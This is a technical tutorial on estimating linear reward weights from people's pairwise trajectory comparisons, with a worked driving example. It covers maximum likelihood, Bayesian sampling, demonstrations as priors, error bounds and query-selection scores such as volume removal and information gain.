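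The direction of the weights is not enough to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose the driver shares the car with a passenger whose weights are (0.8, −0.6). The driver prefers B by 0.2 and the passenger prefers A by 0.2, so adding their rewards gives a tie. If the passenger cares twice as much, with weights (1.6, −1.2), A has the higher total. Scaling both people's weights to length 1 removes this difference and gives them equal influence by assumption. The fitted lengths of βw don't solve the problem, since the passenger's could be longer only because the passenger answers more carefully.

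The scale also matters when an engineer adds another term to the learned reward. Suppose the engineer gives A a bonus of 0.5 for reaching the destination earlier. With weights of (0.6, −0.8), A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3, so the car follows A. With weights of (3, −4), which fit the person's answers equally well, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.5, so the car follows B. The engineer could instead make early arrival a feature and show the person pairs in which it varies, so that the answers determine its weight.

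## How are the weights computed from the answers?

Two standard methods compute weights from the answers, and both start from the probability that the logistic response model gives to those answers. Maximum likelihood finds the set of weights that makes the recorded answers most probable. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights.

### Maximum likelihood

Because the model treats the answers as independent given the weights, the logarithm of the probability of the whole record, called the log-likelihood, is a sum:

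ℓ(w) = Σᵢ log σ(β w·zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of the trajectory the person chose in query i minus that of the one she rejected. It equals ψᵢ if she answered "A" and −ψᵢ if she answered "B".

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. The outcome is whether she chose A, and the numbers are the feature differences. Ordinary logistic regression also adds a constant, called the intercept, to every log-odds. The reward model has no intercept because it would represent a habit of favouring whichever clip comes first. A researcher who suspects such a habit can include the intercept and estimate it along with the weights.

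Suppose the driver answers 60 queries, 20 for each of three feature differences.

| Feature difference | Times she chose the first trajectory | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 19 of 20 | 0.928 |
| (0, 1) | 1 of 20 | 0.028 |
| (1, 1) | 5 of 20 | 0.272 |

To find the best weights, an algorithm follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which ℓ rises fastest:

∇ℓ(w) = β Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) ψᵢ

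where yᵢ is 1 for the answer "A" and 0 for "B", and pᵢ = σ(β w·ψᵢ) is the predicted probability of "A". Each answer pushes the weights along its feature difference, and it pushes harder the more it surprised the model. At w = (0, 0), every prediction is one half, and with β = 5 the gradient is (20, −70). The search therefore begins mainly by lowering the closeness weight. It stops where the gradient is zero, at about (0.51, −0.71). These weights price a unit of closeness at 1.39 units of speed, and the true figure is 1.33.

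The second derivative tells us whether the search could have stopped in the wrong place. Along any direction v, it is

−β² Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·ψᵢ)²

No term in this sum can be negative, so the second derivative is never positive and ℓ is concave. Any point with zero gradient is therefore a global maximum, wherever the search began. Several weight vectors can share that maximum, but only if they differ along a direction v with v·ψᵢ = 0 for every query. If every clip comes from dense traffic, for example, raising the speed weight and lowering the closeness weight by the same amount leaves ℓ unchanged. With a neural network reward, ℓ is not guaranteed to be concave, because the network's output is not linear in its parameters.

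The same formula gives the precision of the estimate, since a more sharply curved peak means smaller standard errors. In this example, the standard errors are about 0.15 for the speed weight and 0.16 for the closeness weight. The standard error is 0.10 for the sum of the two weights and 0.29 for their difference. Each answer adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when the outcome is hardest to predict. At the fitted weights, one answer about the (1, 1) pair adds as much curvature as three answers about (1, 0) or seven about (0, 1).

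### When some weights explain every answer

Now suppose the driver has answered only once for each of the three feature differences and has made no mistakes. She chose the faster car, the car with more room, and B over A. The true weights give these answers a probability of 0.68 at β = 5. Doubling the weights raises that to 0.88, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.993. Larger multiples bring the probability closer to 1, but no finite weights reach it, so the search keeps increasing the weights without limit.

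Statisticians call the answers separable when some set of weights gives the chosen trajectory the higher reward in every comparison. This is normal early in a session. Such weights always exist, even if some answers are mistaken, as long as there are no more answers than features and no comparison's feature difference is a linear combination of the others.

Although the weights grow without bound, their direction converges. Here it approaches (0.45, −0.89), the unit vector that makes the smallest of the three reward differences as large as possible. With these weights, one unit of closeness offsets 2 units of speed. The geometry of the three questions determines this ratio, because answers without any errors give no information about how strong each preference is.

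The usual fix is to subtract a penalty such as (λ/2)‖w‖² from the log-likelihood, so that larger weights are chosen only if they improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty. With λ = 1, the three answers give an estimate of (0.31, −0.71). This penalty is equivalent to giving each weight a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, then maximising the posterior. Limiting w to a length of at most 1 also works and gives (0.41, −0.91), which is at the limit. The penalty also removes level ridges, because subtracting it makes the function being maximised curve downwards in every direction.

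Both fixes stop the algorithm from becoming almost certain after three answers, but neither makes the estimate accurate. Both still give closeness an estimated worth of more than 2 units of speed, because so few answers can't correct that.

### Updating a belief

A Bayesian algorithm doesn't have to commit to one estimate. Applying Bayes' rule after every answer gives, up to rescaling:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × Πᵢ σ(β w·zᵢ)

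This example uses three equally likely candidates, β = 5, and the query about A and B. The driver answers "B". Later she sees the same pair again and answers "A".

| Candidate weights | Reward difference w·ψ | Probability of "B" | Belief after "B" | Belief after "B" and "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | −0.20 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.463 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | +0.20 | 0.269 | 0.261 | 0.463 |
| (0.96, −0.28) | +0.68 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.074 |

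We get the fourth column by dividing each probability of "B" by their sum, 1.032. The initial values of one third cancel. This one answer moves the average of the belief from (0.79, −0.56), under which A scores 0.23 higher than B, to (0.66, −0.73), under which B scores 0.07 higher than A.

The contradictory second answer makes the first two candidates equally likely. The last one stays far below its initial one third, because a person with those weights would almost never have answered "B" even once. Two contradictory answers are evidence that the two trajectories are close in reward. The order of the answers does not affect the result.

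### Sampling from the posterior

The weights can take any real value, so the algorithm can't list every candidate in a table. A grid with 100 values per weight has 10,000 points for two features and 100 million for four. There is also no simple formula for the mean of the posterior. Most implementations therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior. *APReL*, by Bıyık and colleagues, describes this as the widely used choice, and the library it presents also represents the posterior with samples.

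Bıyık and Sadigh use a version of the Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights.

1. Start at some w.
2. Propose a nearby point, w′.
3. Divide the posterior at w′ by the posterior at w. The rescaling factor cancels, so the algorithm never has to compute it.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise, move there with a probability equal to the ratio and stay at w if the move fails.
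5. Record the current position and go back to step 2.

Suppose the prior is uniform and the only answer is "B". A proposal to move from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.8, −0.6) then has a ratio of 0.269/0.731, or about 0.37, so the walk accepts it about 37% of the time. It always accepts the reverse move. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If the prior limits the length of w to 1, the ratio is zero for any longer w.

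Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000 samples for each belief, using an adaptive version of the walk that adjusts its proposals to the shape of the samples so far. This helps the walk cover the distribution faster. Neighbouring positions in the walk are similar, so the 1,000 samples hold less information than 1,000 independent draws would.

A random walk with short steps can get stuck if the posterior has several separate peaks, but the logistic model with linear rewards rules this out when the logarithm of the prior is concave. The log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, up to a constant. The log-likelihood is concave, and so is the log-prior for a normal distribution or a uniform one over all weights of length at most 1. Their sum is therefore concave, which makes the posterior log-concave, with its probability in one connected region. The common shortcut of replacing the logistic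 function with min(1, exp(β w·z)) preserves this property because the logarithm of the replacement, min(0, β w·z), is also concave.

The average of the sampled weights estimates the posterior mean, and the share of samples that rank trajectory B above trajectory A estimates the probability that B is better. Because the reward is linear, a trajectory's expected reward is the dot product of the posterior mean and the trajectory's features, so a planner that maximises expected reward needs only the mean. Avoiding risky trajectories also requires the spread of the samples.

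### Starting from a demonstration

The first few comparisons mostly serve to find the right region of the weight space. A demonstration can do that more quickly. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, propose a method called DemPref, in which the person first performs the task once or a few times and then answers queries. Each demonstration ξᴰ multiplies the uniform prior by

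exp(βᴰ w·φ(ξᴰ))

and the result is the starting belief for the comparisons. The coefficient βᴰ is separate from β, so the designer can treat a clumsy demonstration as weaker evidence than an answer.

In simulation, a single demonstration saved between 10 and 25 queries.

| Simulated task | Queries after one demonstration | Queries without one, for the same alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
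| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Robot arm reaching for a goal | 10 | 20 |

The demonstrations came from a program that maximised the true reward, which most people could not do with a joystick. Adding more demonstrations did not always help. On the robot arm task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues think the demonstrations for this task were of lower quality, so using three concentrated the belief further from the true weights.

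In a user study, 15 people trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration followed by 15 queries. People judged that the robot did the task better with the combined method, and they preferred to train it that way (p = 0.02 for both). With demonstrations alone, the robot had often learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it never reached for the goal. People did not find the combined method easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each new query. The study is evidence that adding comparisons improves on demonstrations alone, but it had no group that only answered queries, so the evidence for the saving in queries comes from the simulations.

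DemPref's formula for the prior leaves out a denominator that depends on w. If a person picks a demonstration by softmax from all possible trajectories, its probability is exp(βᴰ w·φ(ξᴰ)) divided by the sum of the same expression over every trajectory she could have chosen. Suppose the driver demonstrates the trajectory with speed 1.0 and closeness 0.2, and βᴰ is 5. Starting from the same three equally likely candidates, DemPref's formula puts 70 per cent of the belief on (0.96, −0.28) and 7 per cent on the true weights. The driver kept her distance, but the closeness feature is still slightly above zero, so the formula counts the demonstration as evidence that she likes being close. If we include the denominator, with A, B and the demonstration as the possible trajectories, the true weights get the largest share, 45 per cent, and (0.96, −0.28) gets 16. Measuring features from an average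 trajectory instead of from zero also removes most of the problem. The simulated savings suggest that the omission did little harm on those three tasks, but a designer with other features should check.

A variant of DemPref also uses the demonstration after the first stage. The person ranks her demonstration together with two new trajectories, and the top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next query. The likelihood of a ranking is the softmax probability of choosing the best of the three, multiplied by that of choosing the better of the remaining two. At β = 5, the driver would rank the trajectory with reward 0.44 first, B second and A last with probability 0.595 × 0.731 = 0.435. In simulation, the algorithm learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a choice of the best of five.

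Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives, since the algorithm doesn't influence it, but the algorithm can choose better queries if it already knows about the demonstration. They present this as a theorem, assuming that people demonstrate by softmax and that the algorithm selects queries by information gain. The argument is solid for a single query. It is less secure for a longer series, because picking the best next query each time can yield less total information than some other series would. The advice still seems right in practice.

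### How accurate is the estimate?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a limit on the error of the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ when the reward is linear and people answer by the logistic model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_D ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²]

where w* is the true weight vector, and β is absorbed into the weights.

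| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of comparisons |
| d | Number of features |
| δ | Accepted chance that the bound fails, such as 0.05 |
| B | Upper limit on the length of the weight vector |
| L | Upper limit on the length of any feature vector |
| γ | 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), the slope of the logistic curve at LB |
| λ | A small number that keeps the mathematics well behaved when the queries leave some direction unexplored |
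| C | A constant whose value the theorem does not give |

The theorem also requires the weights to sum to zero, a convention for models in which every option has its own score. Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form for whole trajectories, using features summed over each trajectory instead of the features of single actions.

The left-hand side is not the ordinary distance between two weight vectors. For an error v = ŵ − w*, it is defined by

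‖v‖²_D = (1/n) Σᵢ (v·ψᵢ)² + λ‖v‖²

Leaving λ aside, this is the average squared error in the reward difference over the queries the person answered. No stronger guarantee is possible in general. Suppose every query came from dense traffic, and the algorithm returned (0.2, −0.4) instead of the true weights (0.6, −0.8). The error is (−0.4, 0.4). Its dot product with (1, 1), the direction of the feature differences in those queries, is zero, so the measured error is zero. On an open road, though, the estimate understates by 0.4 the advantage of driving one unit faster. If the feature differences point in enough directions to identify every weight, λ can be zero, and a small error on the left also means a small error in the weights.

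The bound is useful for its rate. The error shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n, so halving it takes four times as many answers, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the answers needed for the same error. The bound is far too loose for calculating a sample size. In the driving example, βw has length 5 and the features of trajectory A have length 1.8, so γ is about 1/8,200 and 1/γ² is about 67 million. The exponential factor arises because mistakes are rare when preferences are strong, and the 2025 result by Sawarni and colleagues for estimates based on choices alone also has an exponential factor. But γ is calculated as if every query were the worst case, and the 60 answers in the earlier example already gave standard errors of about 0.15.

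Weights that are accurate on the queries can still lead to poor behaviour. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the algorithm collects. They propose a pessimistic algorithm instead, which scores each option by the lowest reward that any plausible weights give it. Some of the weights that fit the dense-traffic answers, such as (−0.1, −0.1), give faster driving on an open road a lower reward, so a pessimistic planner would not speed up there until a comparison had ruled out those weights. In the four-action problem, the shortfall of the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

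Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for many classes of reward model, including typical neural networks, a logistic loss (the negative log-likelihood) close to the minimum does not guarantee that the model ranks pairs correctly. The problem arises when two options are so similar that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount. If that amount is 0.01, a model that ranks the pair correctly has a loss of 0.688, only slightly lower than the 0.698 of a model that ranks it the wrong way round.

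Mohri and Zhong write about language models, but their conditions also cover a weighted sum with a limit on the length of w, provided that trajectories can be arbitrarily similar without having identical features. Their result is consistent with the earlier bound, which limits the size of the error in a reward difference, so a small difference can still have the wrong sign. For a robot, misordering such a pair does little harm if the true rewards are also nearly equal. Mohri and Zhong recommend training the model to separate the two scores by a margin that grows with the difference between the responses. This works for ranking, but it would distort a reward whose differences are supposed to match the log-odds of the answers.

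### Larger models

Sampling works well for four or ten weights. But a neural network reward has thousands of parameters, and even a normal distribution over 5,000 parameters needs a table of 25 million variances and covariances. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which maintains a probability distribution over only 200 numbers.

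1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
2. Find the main directions in which the parameters moved, using a standard matrix decomposition, and collect them in a matrix M.
3. Write the parameters as θ = Mz + θ₀, where θ₀ is the last snapshot and z is a list of 200 numbers. Only z can change from here on.
4. Start with a normal distribution over z and update its mean and covariances after every answer.

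The update uses an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers developed to track moving objects from noisy measurements. It replaces the logistic curve with its tangent at the current estimate and treats the answer, 1 or 0, as a measurement with normally distributed noise. The posterior is then another normal distribution, which the filter computes directly from only the previous one and the latest answer.

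In the driving example, suppose the belief has mean (0.7, −0.7) and a variance of 0.07 for each weight, and that the measurement noise is also 0.07, the values Zhou and Biyik use for their 200 numbers. A and B then have the same estimated reward. After the answer "B", the mean moves to (0.55, −0.85), which makes B's estimated reward 0.30 higher than A's. The variance of the sum of the weights falls from 0.14 to 0.03, while the variance of their difference stays at 0.14 because the query gave no information about the difference.

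An exact Bayesian update would put B ahead by only 0.22. The filter overshoots partly because it uses the same noise variance, 0.07, for every answer. Under the logistic model, an answer's variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fifty–fifty choice and falls below 0.07 when the predicted probability of one option exceeds about 92 per cent. The filter therefore gives too much weight to answers on close calls and too little to answers on easy questions. PreferenceEKF recomputes the tangent five times per answer to reduce the straight-line approximation's error, but Zhou and Biyik found that its performance was sensitive to the noise settings. When the updates were too strong, predictions on new pairs improved for a few queries and then steadily got worse.

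PreferenceEKF was tested on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes, with 60 queries per task. A program answered the queries according to the true reward, with errors in 5 to 15 per cent of its answers. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers significantly better than three common alternatives, one of which trains five separate networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A fourth alternative did about as well (p = 0.064). It trains the network in the ordinary way, then samples from a posterior over only the last layer, which amounts to the linear method of this section with learned features. Its runs took an average of 780 minutes, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF, largely because it retrains from scratch on all the answers whenever a new one arrives.

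The practical gain from PreferenceEKF is therefore more in speed than in accuracy. Using its belief to select queries was not significantly better than selecting them at random (p = 0.077), although a good belief should help with query selection. Robots trained on the learned rewards also performed about equally well whichever method produced the rewards.

When Zhou and Biyik switched to labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted new answers well. They attribute this to disagreement between the workers, which a normal distribution cannot represent because it has only one peak. A linear reward with a log-concave posterior has the same limitation. If half the answers come from people who like speed and half from people who dislike it, the posterior settles on a speed weight near zero, which describes neither group.

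## Which pairs should be shown, and how many answers are needed?

Many pairs provide almost no information about the weights, because all the weights that are still plausible predict the same answer. Most methods therefore use the current belief about the weights to score the available pairs, and show the person the pair with the highest score. Work on linear rewards mainly uses two scores, volume removal and information gain.

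### Volume removal

When Bayes' rule updates the belief after an answer, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 1 before the final rescaling. The shortfall is the volume that the answer removed, and Sadigh and colleagues looked for queries that remove as much of it as possible. The algorithm has to pick a query before it knows the answer, so a common version of the score averages over the two answers:

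expected volume removed = P(A)[1 − P(A)] + P(B)[1 − P(B)] = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

Here P(A) is the predicted chance of the answer "A", averaged over the belief about the weights.

With β = 5, the three candidates (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (0.96, −0.28) give the answer "A" probabilities of 0.269, 0.731 and 0.968 when trajectories A and B are compared. The candidates are equally likely, so the average probability is 0.656 and the score is 1 − 0.656² − 0.344² = 0.451. Bıyık and Sadigh used a more conservative score, the smaller of the two possible removals, which is 0.344 for this pair.

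If the algorithm shows the same clip twice, every candidate predicts "A" with probability one half, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate. The score is 0.5, the highest possible with two options. But rescaling then restores the original belief, so the algorithm learns nothing from the answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of identical trajectories maximises expected volume removal, however many options it has. The cautious version has the same flaw.

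Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimisation is difficult and usually stops at a pair other than identical clips, which happens to be more informative. Offering the answer "About Equal" also helps, because the score is then highest when all three answers are equally likely. Identical clips make "About Equal" more likely than the other two, so they no longer get the highest possible score.

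The flaw arises because the score depends only on P(A), which can be close to one half for two reasons. Some candidates may give a higher reward to one trajectory and some to the other, or each candidate may predict that both answers are about equally likely. If people never made mistakes, a candidate would predict equal odds only for an exact tie, and volume removal would be a sensible score.

### Information gain

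Information gain is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and for a question with two possible answers it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Bıyık and colleagues write the gain from a query as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(P(A)) − average over w of H(P(A | w))

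H(P(A)) measures the uncertainty about the person's answer, and the average measures the uncertainty that would remain if we knew her weights. For trajectories A and B, the first is H(0.656) = 0.929 bits. The uncertainties under the three candidates are 0.840, 0.840 and 0.206 bits, which average 0.629, so the information gain is 0.300 bits.

| Feature difference | Volume removal | Algorithm's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
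|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical clips | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| (1, 1), A and B | 0.451 | 0.929 | 0.629 | 0.300 |
| (2, 2), a wider version of A and B | 0.445 | 0.919 | 0.356 | 0.563 |
| (1, 0), speed alone | 0.048 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.008 |

Volume removal ranks the identical clips first. It also ranks A and B slightly above the wider pair, although the wider pair provides almost twice as much information. In the wider pair, the faster car drives two units faster and two units closer, so each candidate predicts a stronger preference and the person makes fewer mistakes.

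The last row shows that an easy question can be uninformative. On an open road, all three candidates assign a higher reward to the faster car, so the algorithm can already predict the person's likely answer.

In practice, the algorithm estimates the averages using weights sampled from the posterior. Computing information gain this way takes about as much work as computing volume removal, so there is little reason to use volume removal despite its flaw.

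### Easy questions and even odds

The statistical information in one answer is β²p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, where ψ is the feature difference between the two clips. For a given ψ, the information peaks at p = 0.5, consistent with the earlier result that an answer makes the estimated weights most precise when its outcome is hardest to predict. Identical clips also have even odds, but their ψ is zero, so comparing them provides no information.

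Even odds are therefore the right target only when the size of the feature difference is fixed. Suppose we already know the weights roughly and scale the feature difference between A and B by a factor k, to (k, k). The information from an answer is then proportional to k²p(1 − p), which peaks at k = 2.4. With that scaling, the driver picks the better trajectory 92 per cent of the time, and her answer provides 2.2 times as much information as an answer about the original pair.

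The best questions still become harder to decide as the belief narrows. For a narrow belief, the information gain is approximately

β²p(1 − p) × (variance of w·ψ under the belief) / (2 ln 2) bits

Suppose the belief is now a normal distribution around the true weights, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each weight. A pair with ψ = (1.33, 1) has equal rewards under the true weights and provides about 0.03 bits. A and B provide about 0.02, and the speed-only pair provides 0.002. At this stage the algorithm needs to measure the weight of speed relative to closeness, and the best pairs for this are those whose two trajectories the driver values almost equally.

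A driver comparing two clips may see clearly that one car is faster but also closer to the other traffic, and still find the choice hard. Choosing pairs by information gain avoids those that people cannot tell apart, but it does not avoid hard trade-offs like this one. Avoiding them would make the learned weights less precise.

### Tests of the two scores

Bıyık and colleagues compared the scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, ball tossing and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors, generated answers from the softmax model and selected queries from a pool of 500,000 random pairs. Information gain recovered the weights with fewer queries on all four tasks, with or without the "About Equal" answer. The simulated users made clearly fewer mistakes on its queries than on those chosen by volume removal, especially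 early on, but only slightly fewer than on random queries.

These simulated users followed the same response model that the algorithm used to compute information gain, so the comparison with people is stronger evidence. Fifteen people took part in the driving and ball-tossing simulations, and 12 compared motions of a real Fetch arm. They first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. Each person then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question.

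After every question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not distinguish, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant for driving and ball tossing.

At the end of those two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward. They significantly preferred the one for the reward learned using information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch arm because optimising its trajectories took too long.

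The results are good evidence that volume removal wastes people's time, even when it picks from a fixed pool instead of synthesising new trajectories. The evidence for the final behaviour is weaker, since it comes from one comparison per person and task. The study also had no group that answered random questions, so it does not show how much better 15 well-chosen questions are than 15 random ones.

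### Looking one question ahead

Both scores cover only the next answer. Finding the best whole series of questions is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, so researchers greedily pick the best next question each time.

Bıyık and colleagues state a guarantee for greedy information gain. A greedy series with ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best series should provide at least 1 − ε times as much information. With three times as many questions, for example, it should provide at least 95 per cent as much. Their proof relies on information having diminishing returns, meaning that a question contributes less when it is added to a larger set of questions. The guarantee then follows from a 1978 theorem.

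The theorem covers sets of questions fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The standard extension to this case requires a stronger property called adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected value of asking a question never rises as other answers come in, whatever those answers are.

Information gain lacks this property. Suppose only (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) remain, equally likely, and the driver answers "B" when shown A and B. The belief moves to 73–27, and asking the same question again has an expected gain of 0.127 bits. If she then gives the surprising answer, "A", the belief returns to 50–50 and the expected gain rises to 0.160 bits.

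Ellis and colleagues likewise write that greedy information gain has no known theoretical guarantee, citing a later paper by Bıyık and colleagues. They add that the common scores in this field are not adaptive submodular, and cite Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), among others, for objectives that are. But expected volume removal is adaptive submodular, so their statement about the common scores is too broad. If M_A and M_B are the volumes that would remain after each answer, the expected removal is 2M_A M_B/(M_A + M_B). This rises with both volumes, which further answers can only shrink.

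The guarantee for volume removal is therefore sound, but the quantity it covers is of little use. For example, showing five pairs of identical clips in a row removes 97 per cent of the volume and leaves the belief unchanged. Greedy information gain has no such guarantee, but the lack of a proof is a poor reason to avoid it, because it measures the right quantity and does better in the experiments.

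### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues score each query by its information gain minus a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer. They stop when every query's score is negative, and they present this rule as optimal.

Their proof treats later questions as a fixed list, and the rule can fail when those questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the belief is again 73–27, A and B are the only available pair, and each question carries a penalty of 0.13 bits. One more question provides 0.127 bits, so the rule is to stop. A better plan is to ask it and continue only if the driver answers "A", which happens 39 per cent of the time. The next question would then provide 0.160 bits, 0.030 more than the penalty. The plan's expected balance is −0.003 + 0.39 × 0.030, or about +0.009 bits, compared with zero for stopping.

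The loss here is tiny, and the rule remains a reasonable shortcut. The half of the theorem under which questioning continues while some question is worth its cost is also correct. Setting that cost is the harder problem in practice, because someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's time is worth.

Bıyık and colleagues set the cost using 100 simulated users whose true weights they knew, choosing a value that would end questioning when the estimate had levelled off. On 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best moment. A designer working with real people doesn't know their true weights, and so can't tune the cost against them.

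One of the costs they tested favours pairs that differ mostly in a single feature, which should be easier to interpret. In the driving example, the speed-only pair would have a lower cost than the pair A and B. This preference could discourage the trade-off questions that determine the exchange rate, so a designer should keep this part of the cost small once the signs of the weights are clear.

### Asking ten questions at a time

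Bıyık and Sadigh measured how much time batching saves. Across five simulated tasks, their algorithm took 79 to 189 seconds per query when it synthesised queries one at a time, and about 4 to 6 seconds per query when it selected ten at once from a stored pool.

The ten highest-scoring queries make a poor batch because they tend to be nearly identical. Searching for the best combination is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from the top 200. Bıyık and Sadigh instead propose several shortcuts, of which successive elimination is the most successful.

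1. Take the 200 queries with the highest individual scores.
2. Find the two whose feature differences are closest together.
3. Discard whichever of the two has the lower score.
4. Repeat the last two steps until ten queries remain.

In 2024, Biyik and colleagues switched from volume removal to information gain and added a method that scores diversity directly. It uses a determinantal point process, a distribution that gives sets of dissimilar items higher probability. In the simplest form, two queries with information gains g₁ and g₂ and similarity s have a score of g₁²g₂²(1 − s²). Two near-copies with gains of 0.3 bits each and similarity 0.95 score 0.0008. A less similar pair, with gains of 0.3 and 0.2 bits and similarity 0.3, scores higher, at 0.0033. The method builds a batch by repeatedly adding the query that raises the score most.

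It learned faster than the other batch methods on four of five tasks, and successive elimination was fastest on the fifth, the lunar lander. Each test used 100 random reward functions and simulated users who made no mistakes. Picking the ten highest-scoring pairs performed worst overall.

In a batch of ten queries, the last can't be chosen using the answers to the first nine. Bıyık and Sadigh found that choosing queries one at a time required fewer queries than any batch method on the abstract linear task. The one-at-a-time method did poorly on the lunar lander and ball-tossing tasks, however, probably because its search for new trajectories got stuck. Their theoretical guarantee for batches is very cautious because they count only one query in each batch as useful, so a batch size of ten makes the bound on the number of queries ten times larger.

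The timings exaggerate the benefit of batching, because the slow method searched for new trajectories from scratch while the fast one looked them up in a pool, and a pool also speeds up the selection of single queries. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that batching would still save time, because the algorithm has to resample the posterior and rescore the pool only once every ten answers. Batches also let several people answer at the same time, if they have the same preferences. Early answers change the belief most, so it seems sensible to start with small batches and enlarge them later, which both papers suggest as future work.

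### Learning only what affects behaviour

Information gain also rewards telling apart weights that would make the car drive the same way. Ellis and colleagues instead choose the query after which two weight vectors drawn from the updated belief are expected to agree most. The designer supplies the measure of agreement, f(w, w′), and the algorithm picks the query that maximises

Σ_q E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

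where q runs over the possible answers, and the averages E use weights from the current belief.

Suppose the car can follow only A, B or a third trajectory with speed 1.0 and closeness 0.2. The third trajectory has the highest reward under the candidates (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and A has the highest reward under (0.96, −0.28). Let f be 1 if the same trajectory has the highest reward under two candidates, and 0 otherwise. Before any question is asked, the expected value of f is 0.56.

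| Feature difference | Information gain (bits) | Expected agreement on the best trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.563 | 0.67 |
| (1, 2) | 0.550 | 0.85 |

Information gain is slightly higher for the query with ψ = (2, 2), which mostly separates the first candidate from the other two. The query with ψ = (1, 2) separates the third candidate from the rest, and this is the only distinction that affects how the car drives.

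Ellis and colleagues tested the idea on three problems where the algorithm learns a reward in one setting and applies it in another. In the first, the reward had 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the second setting. In another, the algorithm used clips of one feeding robot to learn where to hold a spoon, then applied the reward to a different robot arm. The last used comments from a Reddit forum on pet health to learn a reward for writing quality on a philosophy forum. Their method beat information gain on all three, and they report improvements of up to 85 per cent.

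All the answers were simulated, with errors on about 5 per cent of queries. The experiments also favour the method, because it had access to examples from the second setting and information gain did not. This is realistic for many projects, where engineers know roughly where the robot will work. The choice of f also needs care. On the Reddit task, a measure based on predicting answers eventually did better than one based on ranking comments, even when the researchers scored both by the ranking measure.

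Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier method by Wilde and colleagues that shows the person two trajectories, each the best possible under some plausible weights. It selects the two weight vectors for which mistaking one for the other would lose the most reward. This targets behaviour directly, but requires a planner that can quickly find the best trajectory for any weights.

All of these methods can compare only trajectories that are possible in the given environment. In dense traffic, where all feature differences have the form (k, k), an algorithm can ask about (2, 2) but not (1, 2). CRED, a method by Tung and colleagues, therefore chooses the environment as well as the trajectories. It draws several weight vectors from the belief, plans a good trajectory for each and looks for an environment in which comparing these trajectories would be informative. In the driving example, it could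 move the car to a road where speed and closeness vary separately.

### How many answers?

Each answer provides at most one bit, which sets a minimum on the number of answers needed. Suppose we want to estimate the direction of the weights to within 10 degrees (an alignment of 0.985), whatever the true direction is. With n answers, the algorithm can choose among at most 2ⁿ estimates, and every possible direction must lie within 10 degrees of one of them. This takes at least 5 answers for two features, 10 for four and 16 for six, even if the questions are perfect and the person never errs.

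Real sessions need more answers because people make mistakes and the available pairs rarely split the belief in half. The DemPref simulations used 20 to 35 answers without a demonstration. Bıyık and Sadigh judged that about 70 answers from people were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for ball tossing.

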